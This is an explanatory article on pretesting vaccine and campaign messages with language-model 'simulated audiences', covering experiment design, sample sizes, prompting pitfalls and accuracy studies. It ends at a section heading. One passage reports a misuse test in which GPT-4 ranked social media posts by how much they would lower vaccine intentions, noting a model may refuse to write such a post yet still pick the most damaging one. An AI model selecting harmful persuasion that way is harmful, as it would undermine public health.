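# Pre-testing messages and headlines on simulated audiences: what language models predict and where they mislead

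## What a message pretest is for

A message pretest is a trial of draft messages or headlines before their release, or before a larger and more expensive experiment, to see which works best. Health agencies pretest vaccination appeals, election campaigns pretest advertisements, and news publishers pretest headlines. Pretests long required human participants, but since about 2022 researchers have also run them on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking the model to answer as members of the audience would. How reliable those answers are depends on what the pretest has to find out.

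Suppose a health agency has ten drafts of a text message urging people to get a vaccine. One cites the infection rate in the reader's county, another is signed by the local pharmacist, and another appeals to the protection of others. The agency can afford to test only three of the drafts on people. A poor choice of drafts wastes the test, because the agency can only learn which of those three works best.

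### How an experiment measures a message

The agency's test randomly assigns each person to read message A, B or C, or to read nothing, as part of the control group. This makes the groups similar in age, politics and earlier opinions about vaccines, and the larger the groups, the more similar they are. Any difference in their later answers that is larger than chance would produce therefore comes from the messages. If the agency had instead put message A on posters in clinics and message B on posters in bars, it could not have separated the effect of the wording from the differences between the two sets of readers.

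Suppose everyone then rates their likelihood of getting vaccinated from 0 to 100. If readers of message A average 62 and the control group averages 60, message A has a treatment effect of 2 points. Because this is an average, a few people may have moved a long way, many not at all, and some in the opposite direction. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 2 points becomes a standardised effect of 0.08.

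In a survey experiment, people read randomly assigned texts and then answer the same questions. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, for example, randomly assigned participants to different messages or to none and then measured their attitudes and intentions. Publishers more often use an A/B test, which randomly shows live users one of two or more versions and compares what they do. For headlines, the usual outcome is the click-through rate, the share of people shown a headline who click on it, so 300 clicks from 10,000 people is a rate of 3%. *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, a page from Chartbeat, which sells such tests, also counts "engaged clicks", where the visitor stays and reads, because some people click on a headline and leave at once.

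What people say in survey experiments can differ from what they do in A/B tests. According to *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, three kinds of message together raised stated intentions to get vaccinated by 1.8 percentage points and actual vaccination by 1.2, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is more encouraging for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies, suggests that the relative effectiveness of messages is much the same whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

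An experiment that tests many messages may be run as a megastudy. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines this as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, in one large sample, on one objectively measured outcome. The same design works in a survey, with an answer as the common outcome. A megastudy makes it easier to compare messages. Separate studies differ in their participants, settings and measures, so a message may do better because of those differences rather than its wording. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text reminders about flu shots or no message. The reminders raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points.

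### Why tests on people cost so much

Most messages of the same general kind work about equally well, and detecting the differences between them takes a great many people. In a real case much like the agency's, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, assigned 3.66 million patients of CVS, a US pharmacy chain, to one of eight sets of texts about a COVID-19 booster or to no text. Among patients who got no text, 5.09% had the booster within 30 days. Every set of texts raised that rate. The best, which proposed a particular day, time and branch for the appointment, raised it by 1.20 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 0.95.

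A common rule of thumb shows what a gap of that size demands. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference between two messages that the test should be able to detect. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of registering a real difference of δ at the conventional 5% level of significance. Because δ enters as a square, halving the difference quadruples the sample. To separate the best CVS text from the worst, the rule asks for roughly 140,000 patients per message.

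Tests that measure survey answers need fewer people, but still many. With the agency's scale and its standard deviation of 25, detecting a 5-point gap between two messages takes 400 people per message, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 10,000. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, report that an advertising test costs about $2.50 per participant, a figure they got from practitioners. At that price, detecting a 1-point gap would cost the agency $25,000 per message. Testing ten messages and a control group would cost $275,000, and testing three messages and a control group would cost $100,000.

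A gap of 1 point would probably not be unusually small. Hewitt's team analysed 146 survey experiments that US campaigns had run on 617 video advertisements, and estimated how much the true effects varied after removing sampling noise. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation between advertisements of 0.3 points. In the 2018 races, the average was 2.3 points and the standard deviation was 1.5. These differences are small in points but large relative to the average effect, so an advertisement could easily be 50% more effective than average. Finding this out is worth paying for if a campaign will show the advertisement to millions of people. In the team's simulations of a typical Senate race, the best strategy spent more than a tenth of the media budget on testing.

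Some teams have tested every draft and accepted less precise results. The Communication Initiative's *Persuasive Messaging to Increase COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake Intentions* summarises a study in which Yale researchers tested eleven vaccination messages against a control on 4,361 people, then retested the best performers on a second sample of 5,014. The first round averaged about 360 people per group. On a scale like the agency's, a test with groups of that size can reliably distinguish two messages only if their scores differ by about 5 points or more.

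A test also tends to overestimate the effect of its top-scoring message, because that message usually came first partly by luck. This bias is known as the winner's curse, and Duckworth and Milkman recommend that researchers shrink the top estimate to correct for it. At CVS, the correction lowered the top estimate only from 1.20 to 1.18 points because each group was very large. In a test on a few hundred people, the correction would be much larger.

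### Judgment, focus groups and forecasts

An agency that could not test all ten drafts would traditionally have asked people for their opinion. Editors chose headlines by experience. Campaign consultants held focus groups, which are moderated discussions with a handful of voters. These show how people talk about a message and what they misunderstand. But a focus group has no control group, and as Hewitt and colleagues point out, it may not reveal which of two appeals changes more minds. They also tested rules of thumb, such as preferring a negative or angry tone or an ordinary citizen as the speaker. Features associated with stronger effects in 2018 often had no such association in 2020.

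Another old method is to ask members of the audience how persuasive each draft seems. People who find a message persuasive tend to be the ones it persuades. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that this correlation cannot show the agency which draft is more persuasive, because it concerns differences between people rather than between messages.

Experts' forecasts have been little better. The political scientist Joshua Kalla and colleagues took 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues and measured their effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 laypeople to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and experience did not help the professionals.

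In a similar exercise in the CVS study, Milkman and colleagues showed the eight sets of texts to 163 behavioural scientists with doctorates and 199 laypeople. Both groups expected the most from a text that offered a free ride to the pharmacy, but it came seventh and did no better than the plain reminder. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.24 for the scientists and −0.01 for the laypeople. Both groups also greatly overestimated the effect of every text, the scientists by a factor of 2 to 7 and the laypeople by a factor of 6 to 21. Some of these errors are understandable. The eight effects were hard to rank because they were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, and the scientists' estimates would have been reasonable in a population with a higher baseline vaccination rate. Overrating the free ride is harder to excuse, since it was the only option that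 would have cost a significant amount of money.

### The simulated audience

A simulated audience is a set of answers from a language model, each written as if by a described person, used in place of answers from human respondents. The best-known early account of the idea is *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 thousands of short backstories drawn from real participants in US surveys. They called the results "silicon samples" and proposed that researchers use them to explore hypotheses before paying for studies with people. A month earlier, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had described a similar method for rerunning classic experiments on a model. Some later researchers build each simulated respondent from one real person's earlier answers or interview, and call it a digital twin.

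The agency can test all ten drafts on a simulated audience in an afternoon, for very little money, and spend its budget for human testing on the three that do best. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this use "simulate-then-validate", because the final decision still rests on tests with people. They distinguish it from the bolder practice of checking a model against people in one setting and then using it in place of people in another. Luke Hewitt, the first author of the campaign study, told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that anyone designing a study to raise trust in vaccines could sensibly simulate it first. On this view, trust in the model matters less when it only helps to choose what people will see.

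It matters less, but the agency still needs the model to be right about something, and it should know what.

### Five things to ask of a pretest

The least demanding use of a pretest is to find the sign of an effect, such as whether a message makes people more or less willing to get vaccinated. An agency that only wants to avoid doing harm could stop there. To pick three drafts out of ten, it needs the order of the messages, or at least a good guess at which belong near the top. It doesn't need to know whether the best message raises willingness by half a point or by five.

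The size of an effect matters when deciding how to spend money. Planners choosing between running a campaign and spending the same sum on longer clinic hours need to know how many more people each option would get vaccinated. Researchers also use the effect they expect to find to choose the sample size for their next experiment.

A pretest may also need to predict whether a subgroup responds more strongly than others to messages in general, or whether a different message works best for it. At CVS, the reminders did more for older patients, but the ranking of the eight texts was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.72 between the effects in different subgroups. In the Yale vaccination study, by contrast, people with little confidence in vaccines responded reliably only to the messages about the community's interest. Human forecasters can also mispredict how subgroups will react.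 In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to predict how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. The forecasters expected larger effects among Democrats, but the experiment had found no reliable effect in either party.

Finally, the agency may want the reasons people give, so that it can write a better eleventh draft. An experiment does not supply these. The winning text in the Walmart megastudy told patients that a flu shot was "waiting for you", but the study could not establish why that worked. Follow-up experiments were needed to link the phrase to a sense of exclusivity. Focus groups can provide reasons, though people can be mistaken about what moved them.

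Success on one of these tasks does not guarantee success on the others. The invented figures below show the effects of three messages on people, in points on the agency's scale, alongside two forecasts of those effects.

| Message | Effect on people | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +9.0 | +0.5 |
| B | +1.0 | +6.0 | +1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 |

Forecast X ranks the messages correctly, and its correlation with the human results is 0.99. But its average error is 5.2 points, and it predicts a positive effect for message C, which actually puts people off. Forecast Y reverses the order, so an agency that followed it would send out message C. Its average error is only 1.2 points, though, so it would look much better than X to anyone who checked only the sizes of the effects.

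Forecast X would help the agency choose message A, but it would lead the agency to recruit too few people if used to plan the human experiment. The forecast puts A ahead of B by 3 points, and by the rule of thumb, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 1,100 people per message. The real gap is 1 point, which takes 10,000 per message. With 1,100, the experiment would have roughly a one in six chance of detecting that A is better than B.

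## How a simulated audience is built and questioned

A simulated audience can supply forecasts like X and Y, and the arithmetic is the same as in an experiment on people. The difficult part is writing the prompt, the text that the agency sends to the model, because small choices in it can change the answers.

### One person, one message, one question

The agency first needs a set of profiles that matches the public it wants to reach. The easiest source is an existing survey, since each respondent's age, sex, education and politics can become one profile. Copying whole respondents keeps the combinations of traits realistic, while drawing each trait separately would produce too many unlikely combinations, such as 19-year-old widowers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated the European Social Survey from copied profiles,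 with 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and up to 20 characteristics per person.

Each prompt then combines one profile with one message and one question. For the draft that the local pharmacist signs, a complete prompt might read:

> Answer the question below as this person would.
>
> Age: 58. Sex: male. Education: high-school diploma. Home: a rural county in Ohio. Work: full-time. Party: Republican.
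>
> You have just received this text message: "Hi, this is Dana, your local pharmacist. This year's COVID-19 vaccine is in, and I'd be glad to give you yours. Walk in any day before 7 pm."
>
> How likely are you to get this vaccine in the next month? Reply only with a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means "I definitely will not" and 100 means "I definitely will".

The control version leaves out the paragraph with the text message and changes nothing else.

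A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose the model gives this man a 60% chance of answering 40, a 30% chance of answering 50 and a 10% chance of answering 60. If the provider reveals those probabilities, the agency can compute his average answer, 45, from a single prompt. Otherwise, the agency can send the prompt several times and average the replies.

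Here are invented averages for four profiles, each under three conditions.

| Profile | No message | County infection rate | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 34, Democrat | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Man, 58, Republican | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Woman, 71, independent | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Man, 26, independent | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| Average | 60 | 64 | 65 |

Subtracting the control average gives an estimated treatment effect of 4 points for the draft with the infection rate and 5 points for the draft with the pharmacist. A real run would use several hundred profiles. Testing ten drafts and a control on 500 profiles takes 5,500 prompts.

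The model answers as every profile under every condition, with no memory of the other messages, so chance differences between groups can't distort the comparison as they can in an experiment on people. But the result depends on how the model simulates particular kinds of people. The pharmacist message leads only because of the 58-year-old Republican, and without him the infection-rate message would win by 2 points. Adding more profiles, unlike adding more participants, gives a more precise estimate only of the model's average answer, which may differ from what people would answer.

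Most researchers send the model one question at a time and reset it between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) contrasts this with "fast" sampling, in which one long prompt requests a large batch of simulated answers. This takes fewer prompts, but the model then writes each respondent's answers with earlier respondents' answers in its context. The prompts in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) also include up to three of the simulated person's own earlier answers. The study gives each simulated person one of three wordings of the instruction, one of three wordings of the profile and a random order of traits, so that no single arbitrary phrasing affects the whole sample.

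### Direct forecasts, role-play and digital twins

The agency could also skip the simulated audience, paste all ten drafts into one prompt, describe the public it wants to reach, and ask the model to rank the drafts or estimate the effect of each. This method costs the least to run, but it gives no spread of answers to inspect, and nothing on subgroups unless the agency asks. It also gives the model the same task as the behavioural scientists in the CVS study, who wrongly expected the free ride to work best. A model that has learned from what experts write may well make the same mistakes.

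Role-played profiles, as in the example, produce an answer for each simulated person, so the agency can break the results down by age or party. These breakdowns are useful only if the model uses the profiles well, and the evidence on this is discouraging. When Wang's profiles contained only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Adding politics, education, income and household details did not consistently improve it further, and the simulated individuals' answers were almost unrelated to those of the real people they were based on. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results estimated the country averages better than any of the simulations.

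Wang used two small models from 2024. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested three newer ones on two vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. An ordinary regression that used the same six characteristics matched people's real answers better than the models did in four of the six comparisons, and the models never clearly beat it. The regression had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers. Both studies concern opinions that people already hold, whereas a pretest has to predict how a message changes them. A model could predict that change well even if it predicts existing opinions poorly.

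A digital twin is built from much more information, all of it about one real person, and predicts that person's responses. Wang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that twins reproduced people's answers 82–86% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. Twins also narrow some of the gaps in accuracy between subgroups. They are expensive to build, since somebody has to interview or survey every person first. A twin that accurately predicts a person's opinions also may not predict what would change them. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites a study by Toubia and colleagues of 11 behavioural economics experiments, in which simulations predicted individuals' answers accurately but replicated only about half of the treatment effects.

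### Models trained on past experiments

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, in this case the results of earlier experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built the SocSci210 dataset from 210 survey experiments on representative US samples. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. Each training example contains a participant's demographic profile, the text they read, the question, and the answer the model should learn to predict. The team trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

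Kolluri and colleagues scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the human distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, training cut their best model's distance from 0.205 to 0.151, an improvement of 26%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 0.174, so the trained model's distance was 13% lower. These distances come from the preprint, and the percentages follow from them. In the abstract of the conference version, they reported improvements of 36% and 15%.

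Either comparison overstates the gain. Before training, the model did no better than a uniform guess across the scale, which scored 0.203. GPT-4o improved to 0.161 when its prompt included five people's answers to a similar question, so the trained model was only about 6% better.

In a test closer to the agency's problem, the team trained a smaller model on three-quarters of the experimental conditions and tested it on the remaining conditions of the same studies. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. This suggests that an agency with human results for seven of ten drafts might predict the answers to the other three. But the distance measures how closely the model matches the answers under each condition, while the agency cares about the differences between conditions, which are usually a small fraction of the spread of answers. A model that had learned how people usually answer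 the question but ignored the message could therefore score very well and still be useless for choosing a draft.

### Turning free text into ratings

Language models can give unrealistic answers when asked for a numerical rating. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive had models play shoppers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product. The models typically chose 3, while most real shoppers chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the models reply briefly in their own words, then converted each reply into a rating.

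The conversion uses five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, running from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. A second program turns the reply and the anchors into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings, and measures how close the reply is to each anchor. If s_r is the similarity to the anchor for rating r, and s_min is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating r is

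p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / Σ_k (s_k − s_min)

where the sum runs over all five ratings. Suppose the reply "I might try it if the price is right" has similarities of 0.60, 0.63, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.70 to the five anchors. Subtracting 0.60 leaves 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.10, which add up to 0.35. A rating of 4 then has a probability of 0.14/0.35, or 40%, and the average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction the five probabilities would be almost equal, because any two sentences about buying something resemble each other.

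Maier's team tested the method on 57 surveys about new personal care products, with 9,300 human responses in total, and gave each simulated shopper the demographic profile of a real participant. With GPT-4o, the correlation between the human and simulated average ratings across the 57 products was about 0.72. Two groups of people would not agree perfectly either, so the team also split each survey's participants at random into halves and correlated the averages of the halves, which gave a ceiling of about 0.80. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives the method's score of 90% of human test–retest reliability. This is not the percentage of people or products that the method predicted correctly. The ceiling is fairly low because people rated the products similarly, with most averages within a few tenths of a point of 4.0.

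The outcome was also stated purchase intent rather than actual purchases. The study compared different products, each with its own panel of raters, whereas the agency wants to compare messages about one vaccine. The team had adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. In its favour, the model seems to have drawn on the details of each product. A conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys reached 65% of the ceiling on the other half, while the language model reached 88% in the same comparison. The conventional program knew only the shoppers' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source.

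The conversion may not be necessary for ranking products. When GPT-4o read the product descriptions as plain text instead of as images, asking it for a number achieved 89.6% of the ceiling, while the free-text method achieved 82.5%. The ratings it gave as numbers were about a point too low on average. The conversion did improve the distribution of the answers in every such comparison.

A simulated audience can closely match the distribution of human answers and still rank products poorly, as another of the team's experiments shows. When they ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash without demographic profiles, the similarity between its distribution and the human one rose from 0.80 to 0.91 out of 1, and the average rating was about right. But its score for ranking the products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50% with the best set of anchors, and from 91% to 15.5% with the average of all six sets. Without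 profiles, the simulated shoppers liked nearly everything.

### What the model fills in

The same 58-year-old man appears in all three columns of the agency's table, but the model may not be simulating the same man each time. The prompt gives six facts about him and leaves the rest open, including how he feels about vaccines and whether he knows his pharmacist. People who get a friendly text from a pharmacist tend to be regular customers. A model that has learned this association may answer as a regular customer in the pharmacist condition and as someone else in the control condition. The difference between the two answers would then reflect both the message and the change of person.

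Gui and Toubia demonstrated the problem by varying the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice their regular level. They asked GPT-4o mini, in the role of a customer, to fill in facts that the prompt had left out. As a product's price went up, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. They then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product. As the price rose, simulated demand rose at first and then fell, whereas demand among about 1,000 people who answered the same question fell steadily.

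Gui and Toubia attribute this to an ambiguity in the prompt, which can be read as a question about what customers do when an experimenter sets the price at $5 or about what they do in places where the price happens to be $5. In causal notation, the first is P(Y | do(D)) and the second is P(Y | D), where Y is the purchase, D is the price and "do" marks an intervention. An experiment measures the first. Most of a model's training text describes ordinary life, where an expensive product often sits beside other expensive products, so the model is liable to answer the second question. Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not solve this, because no model can give two different correct answers to the same prompt.

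Adding facts to the prompt can make a simulation more accurate or less accurate. A fact in the prompt tends to carry more weight in the model's answer than it would in a real decision. Demographic profiles improved the simulated demand curves, but when Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a competing drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the researchers increased the number of personal traits in steps from 14 to 30, and the error first fell and then rose.

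Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt asks the model to act as an expert in predicting customer behaviour, explains that the price was random within a stated range, and adds that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on human answers about other kinds of product reduced the error far more, to 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the revised one. The revised prompt also stops asking the model to be the customer, so some of the gain may come from that change and not from the information about the design.

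Telling the model about the comparison also carries a risk. Researchers hide the purpose of an experiment from human participants because people who guess it may give the answer they think the researcher wants. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) recommends the same secrecy with models. Their training text describes many classic experiments, so a model that recognises the set-up may reproduce the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested models for classic psychological effects, provides some evidence of this, as some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

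Prices are an easy test because a model would have looked accurate just by repeating the textbook rule that people buy less as prices rise. If the agency announces that it is comparing vaccine messages, the model may give the effects that such messages are supposed to have, and the CVS forecasts showed how wrong those expectations can be. Since extra prompts cost little, the agency could test its drafts both with and without announcing the comparison, and put more trust in those that do well under both.

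The agency can also check whether the simulated people differ between conditions. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, ask each simulated person about something the message could not have affected, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers between conditions. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. The agency might ask about last year's flu shot. If 50% of the control group and 62% of those who read the pharmacist's text report having had one, the distance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12. Some of the text's apparent effect would then probably come from an audience that was already more willing to get a flu shot. Small distances also arise by chance, so the agency should first measure the distance between two runs of the same prompt.

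Lin's team found such shifts in models from several developers, both in surveys and in simulated conversations with a chatbot. To reduce them, the team asked the simulated people for more details about themselves, added the same set of these details to the profile in every condition, and repeated the test. In the survey experiments this eventually reduced the shifts, although adding region, income, education and marital status at first made them larger in several models. Questions closely related to the topic helped more. For the agency, that would mean adding a person's past vaccinations and trust in doctors to the profile before their marital status.

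### Wording, answer format and model version

Every set-up in this section involves choices that a careful researcher could make differently. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail and whether the questions came singly or together. Set-ups that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants, often did badly on another, such as the distribution of answers. Cummins then repeated one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the human and the simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher acting in good faith could report the method as a success or a failure, depending on the set-up.

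In Huang and Lee's human sample, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same profiles and prompt, but all of GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents agreed, while 34% of Claude's disagreed. A more formal prompt, with the profile as a list instead of sentences, brought the simulated answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety closer to the human distribution in two models and moved them further away in the third. Replacing a dollar income with an income bracket made GPT-5.4-mini's distribution of answers on vaccine safety less accurate and Claude's more accurate. When the researchers reran their original prompt one to two months later, accuracy had improved for one of these two models and worsened for the other. They could not tell whether the companies had updated the models or the results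 varied from run to run.

The answer format can even reverse a ranking. Wang asked most questions on a numerical scale, such as 0–10, without explaining what the ends meant. On some questions where a higher number meant less of something, the simulated answers ranked the countries in reverse. Describing both ends of the scale in words corrected the order, which is why the agency's prompt explains both 0 and 100.

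Some of these errors would cancel in a message pretest. If a model makes every simulated respondent 20 points too sceptical regardless of the message, subtracting the control average removes that error. But subtraction doesn't correct errors that vary with the message, or the distortion that arises when answers cluster at one end of the scale. GPT-5.4-mini put 68% of Huang and Lee's respondents in the top category for vaccine safety, where no message could raise their answers further.

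The agency should therefore settle its prompt before it looks at any results. Otherwise a colleague who likes the pharmacist's draft could keep adjusting the prompt until that draft wins. The agency should also run all ten drafts through several reasonable prompts and at least two models, and record the model versions and dates. If the pharmacist's draft ranks first with one prompt layout and seventh with another, its first place reflects the layout more than the text.

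## How well simulated audiences predict survey experiments

The direct way to judge a simulated audience is to rerun on it experiments whose human results are already known. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues did this with 70 survey experiments in a study published in *Nature* in July 2026. The experiments had measured 469 effects in nationally representative US samples totalling 119,330 people. They were also preregistered, meaning that the original researchers recorded their plans before collecting any data. This makes the archive a fairer test than a collection of published findings, because journals favour experiments that worked, and a model could do well on those by predicting that every experiment works.

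### The Nature study

The team had a language model role-play survey respondents, much as the agency would. According to the economist Steve Bickley, they gave GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and asked how those people would respond. They then compared each simulated treatment effect with the human result.

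The predicted and actual effects correlated strongly. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper from 2024, had put the correlation at 0.85 across 476 effects and 105,165 participants. If effects and forecasts are normally distributed, a forecast with correlation r puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order with probability

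½ + arcsin(r)/π

which is 82% when r is 0.85. The team also got high correlations from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. That matters for checking the work later, since a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice, as Bickley points out.

The model was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, so an agency that used them to plan a human experiment would recruit about a quarter of the people it needed. As with forecast X, the high correlation does not reveal this error. Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples.

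The team surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such forecasts and what risks they saw. They also tried out several uses on their archives, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and picking out findings that need replication. To test the potential for misuse, they asked whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. This takes the same ability to rank messages that the health agency wants, but uses the opposite end of the ranking. Bickley warns that a model may refuse to write an anti-vaccination post and still pick the most damaging one from a list.

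### The comparison with human forecasters

GPT-4's accuracy on the 70 experiments was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues had made the slightly stronger claim that the model equalled or surpassed human forecasters. A pooled forecast averages many people's guesses. It is usually more accurate than a typical individual's forecast because some of their errors cancel out, which makes it harder to match than one expert's.

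People also overestimate treatment effects on average, which is the model's main weakness. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found this in forecasts collected for 100 research projects, although the average forecast was quite predictive of the real effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

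Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than using either alone. This can happen only if the two make partly different mistakes. Suppose each forecast has a correlation of r with the real effects and the two have a correlation of c with each other. After putting them on the same scale, their average has a correlation of

r × √(2/(1 + c))

with the real effects. If r is 0.4 and c is 0.5, the average reaches 0.46. If the model only repeats what the people think, c is 1 and the agency gains nothing by asking both.

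Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar result for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results*, they asked GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 119 human experts to forecast the experiment's findings. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecast and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

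But the experts' own score suggests that these effects were fairly easy to predict. The behavioural scientists who forecast the effects of the CVS booster texts scored only 0.24. A model that matches experts could therefore be very good or nearly useless, depending on what is being predicted.

### Why rival messages on one topic are harder

The Nature team assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, up from nine megastudies and 346 effects in the working paper. Correlations were lower in this archive than in the main one, but comparable with those of pooled expert forecasters.

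This result is more relevant to the agency than the 0.85. The 70 experiments in the main archive average fewer than seven effects each, so a forecaster can score well by knowing which experiments produce larger effects. The megastudies average about 40 effects each, so predicting them depends much more on telling apart treatments that have the same goal, as the agency must with its ten drafts.

An invented example shows how far the two abilities can diverge. One experiment is on vaccine texts and the other is on how readers judge a crime, each with three versions.

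| Experiment | Version | Effect on people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine text | A | 1 | 3 |
| Vaccine text | B | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccine text | C | 3 | 1 |
| Crime report | D | 11 | 13 |
| Crime report | E | 12 | 12 |
| Crime report | F | 13 | 11 |

Across all six rows, the correlation between forecast and effect is 0.95, because the forecasts correctly predict that crime reports move people more than vaccine texts do. Within each experiment the correlation is −1, so the forecasts rank the effects in reverse order.

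More generally, let s be the share of the variation in effects that lies between experiments, and suppose it is the same for the forecasts. Then the pooled correlation is

r = s × r_between + (1 − s) × r_within

where r_between measures how well the forecaster predicts the average effect of each experiment and r_within how well it predicts the differences inside each one. If s is 0.8 and r_between is 0.95, a pooled correlation of 0.85 requires an r_within of only 0.45. With that, the agency would put two drafts in the right order 65% of the time instead of 82%. These values are assumptions, and s could be lower in the real archive. A figure pooled over 15 megastudies may also still include some differences between topics.

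Knowing the direction of effects can also inflate a pooled correlation. If the effects in a set of experiments were normally distributed around zero, a forecaster who knew only the direction of each one, and guessed the same size every time, would achieve a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80. The same forecaster could not have ranked the eight CVS texts, because all of them raised vaccination.

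Some of the drop in the megastudies may not be the model's fault, however. The human results contain sampling error, and where messages have similar effects, that error makes up more of the differences between them. Suppose the true effects of the agency's drafts have a standard deviation of 1 point, and answers have a standard deviation of 25, as before. With n people per message, even a forecaster who knew every true effect would on average achieve a correlation of only about

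1/√(1 + 25²/n)

with the measured effects. That is 0.78 with 1,000 people per message and 0.60 with 360, the group size in the first round of the Yale vaccination study. A model that scored 0.4 against the smaller test would have a correlation of about 0.66 with the true effects. Megastudies also often measure what people do instead of what they say, which brings difficulties of its own.

The comparison with experts is less reassuring here than in the main archive. A forecaster with the CVS scientists' correlation of 0.24 puts 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. If GPT-4 ranks rival messages about as accurately as these scientists, it can slightly improve the agency's odds of choosing the better message, but the agency may well discard the best draft.

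### Realistic answers and wrong effects: a test on climate messages

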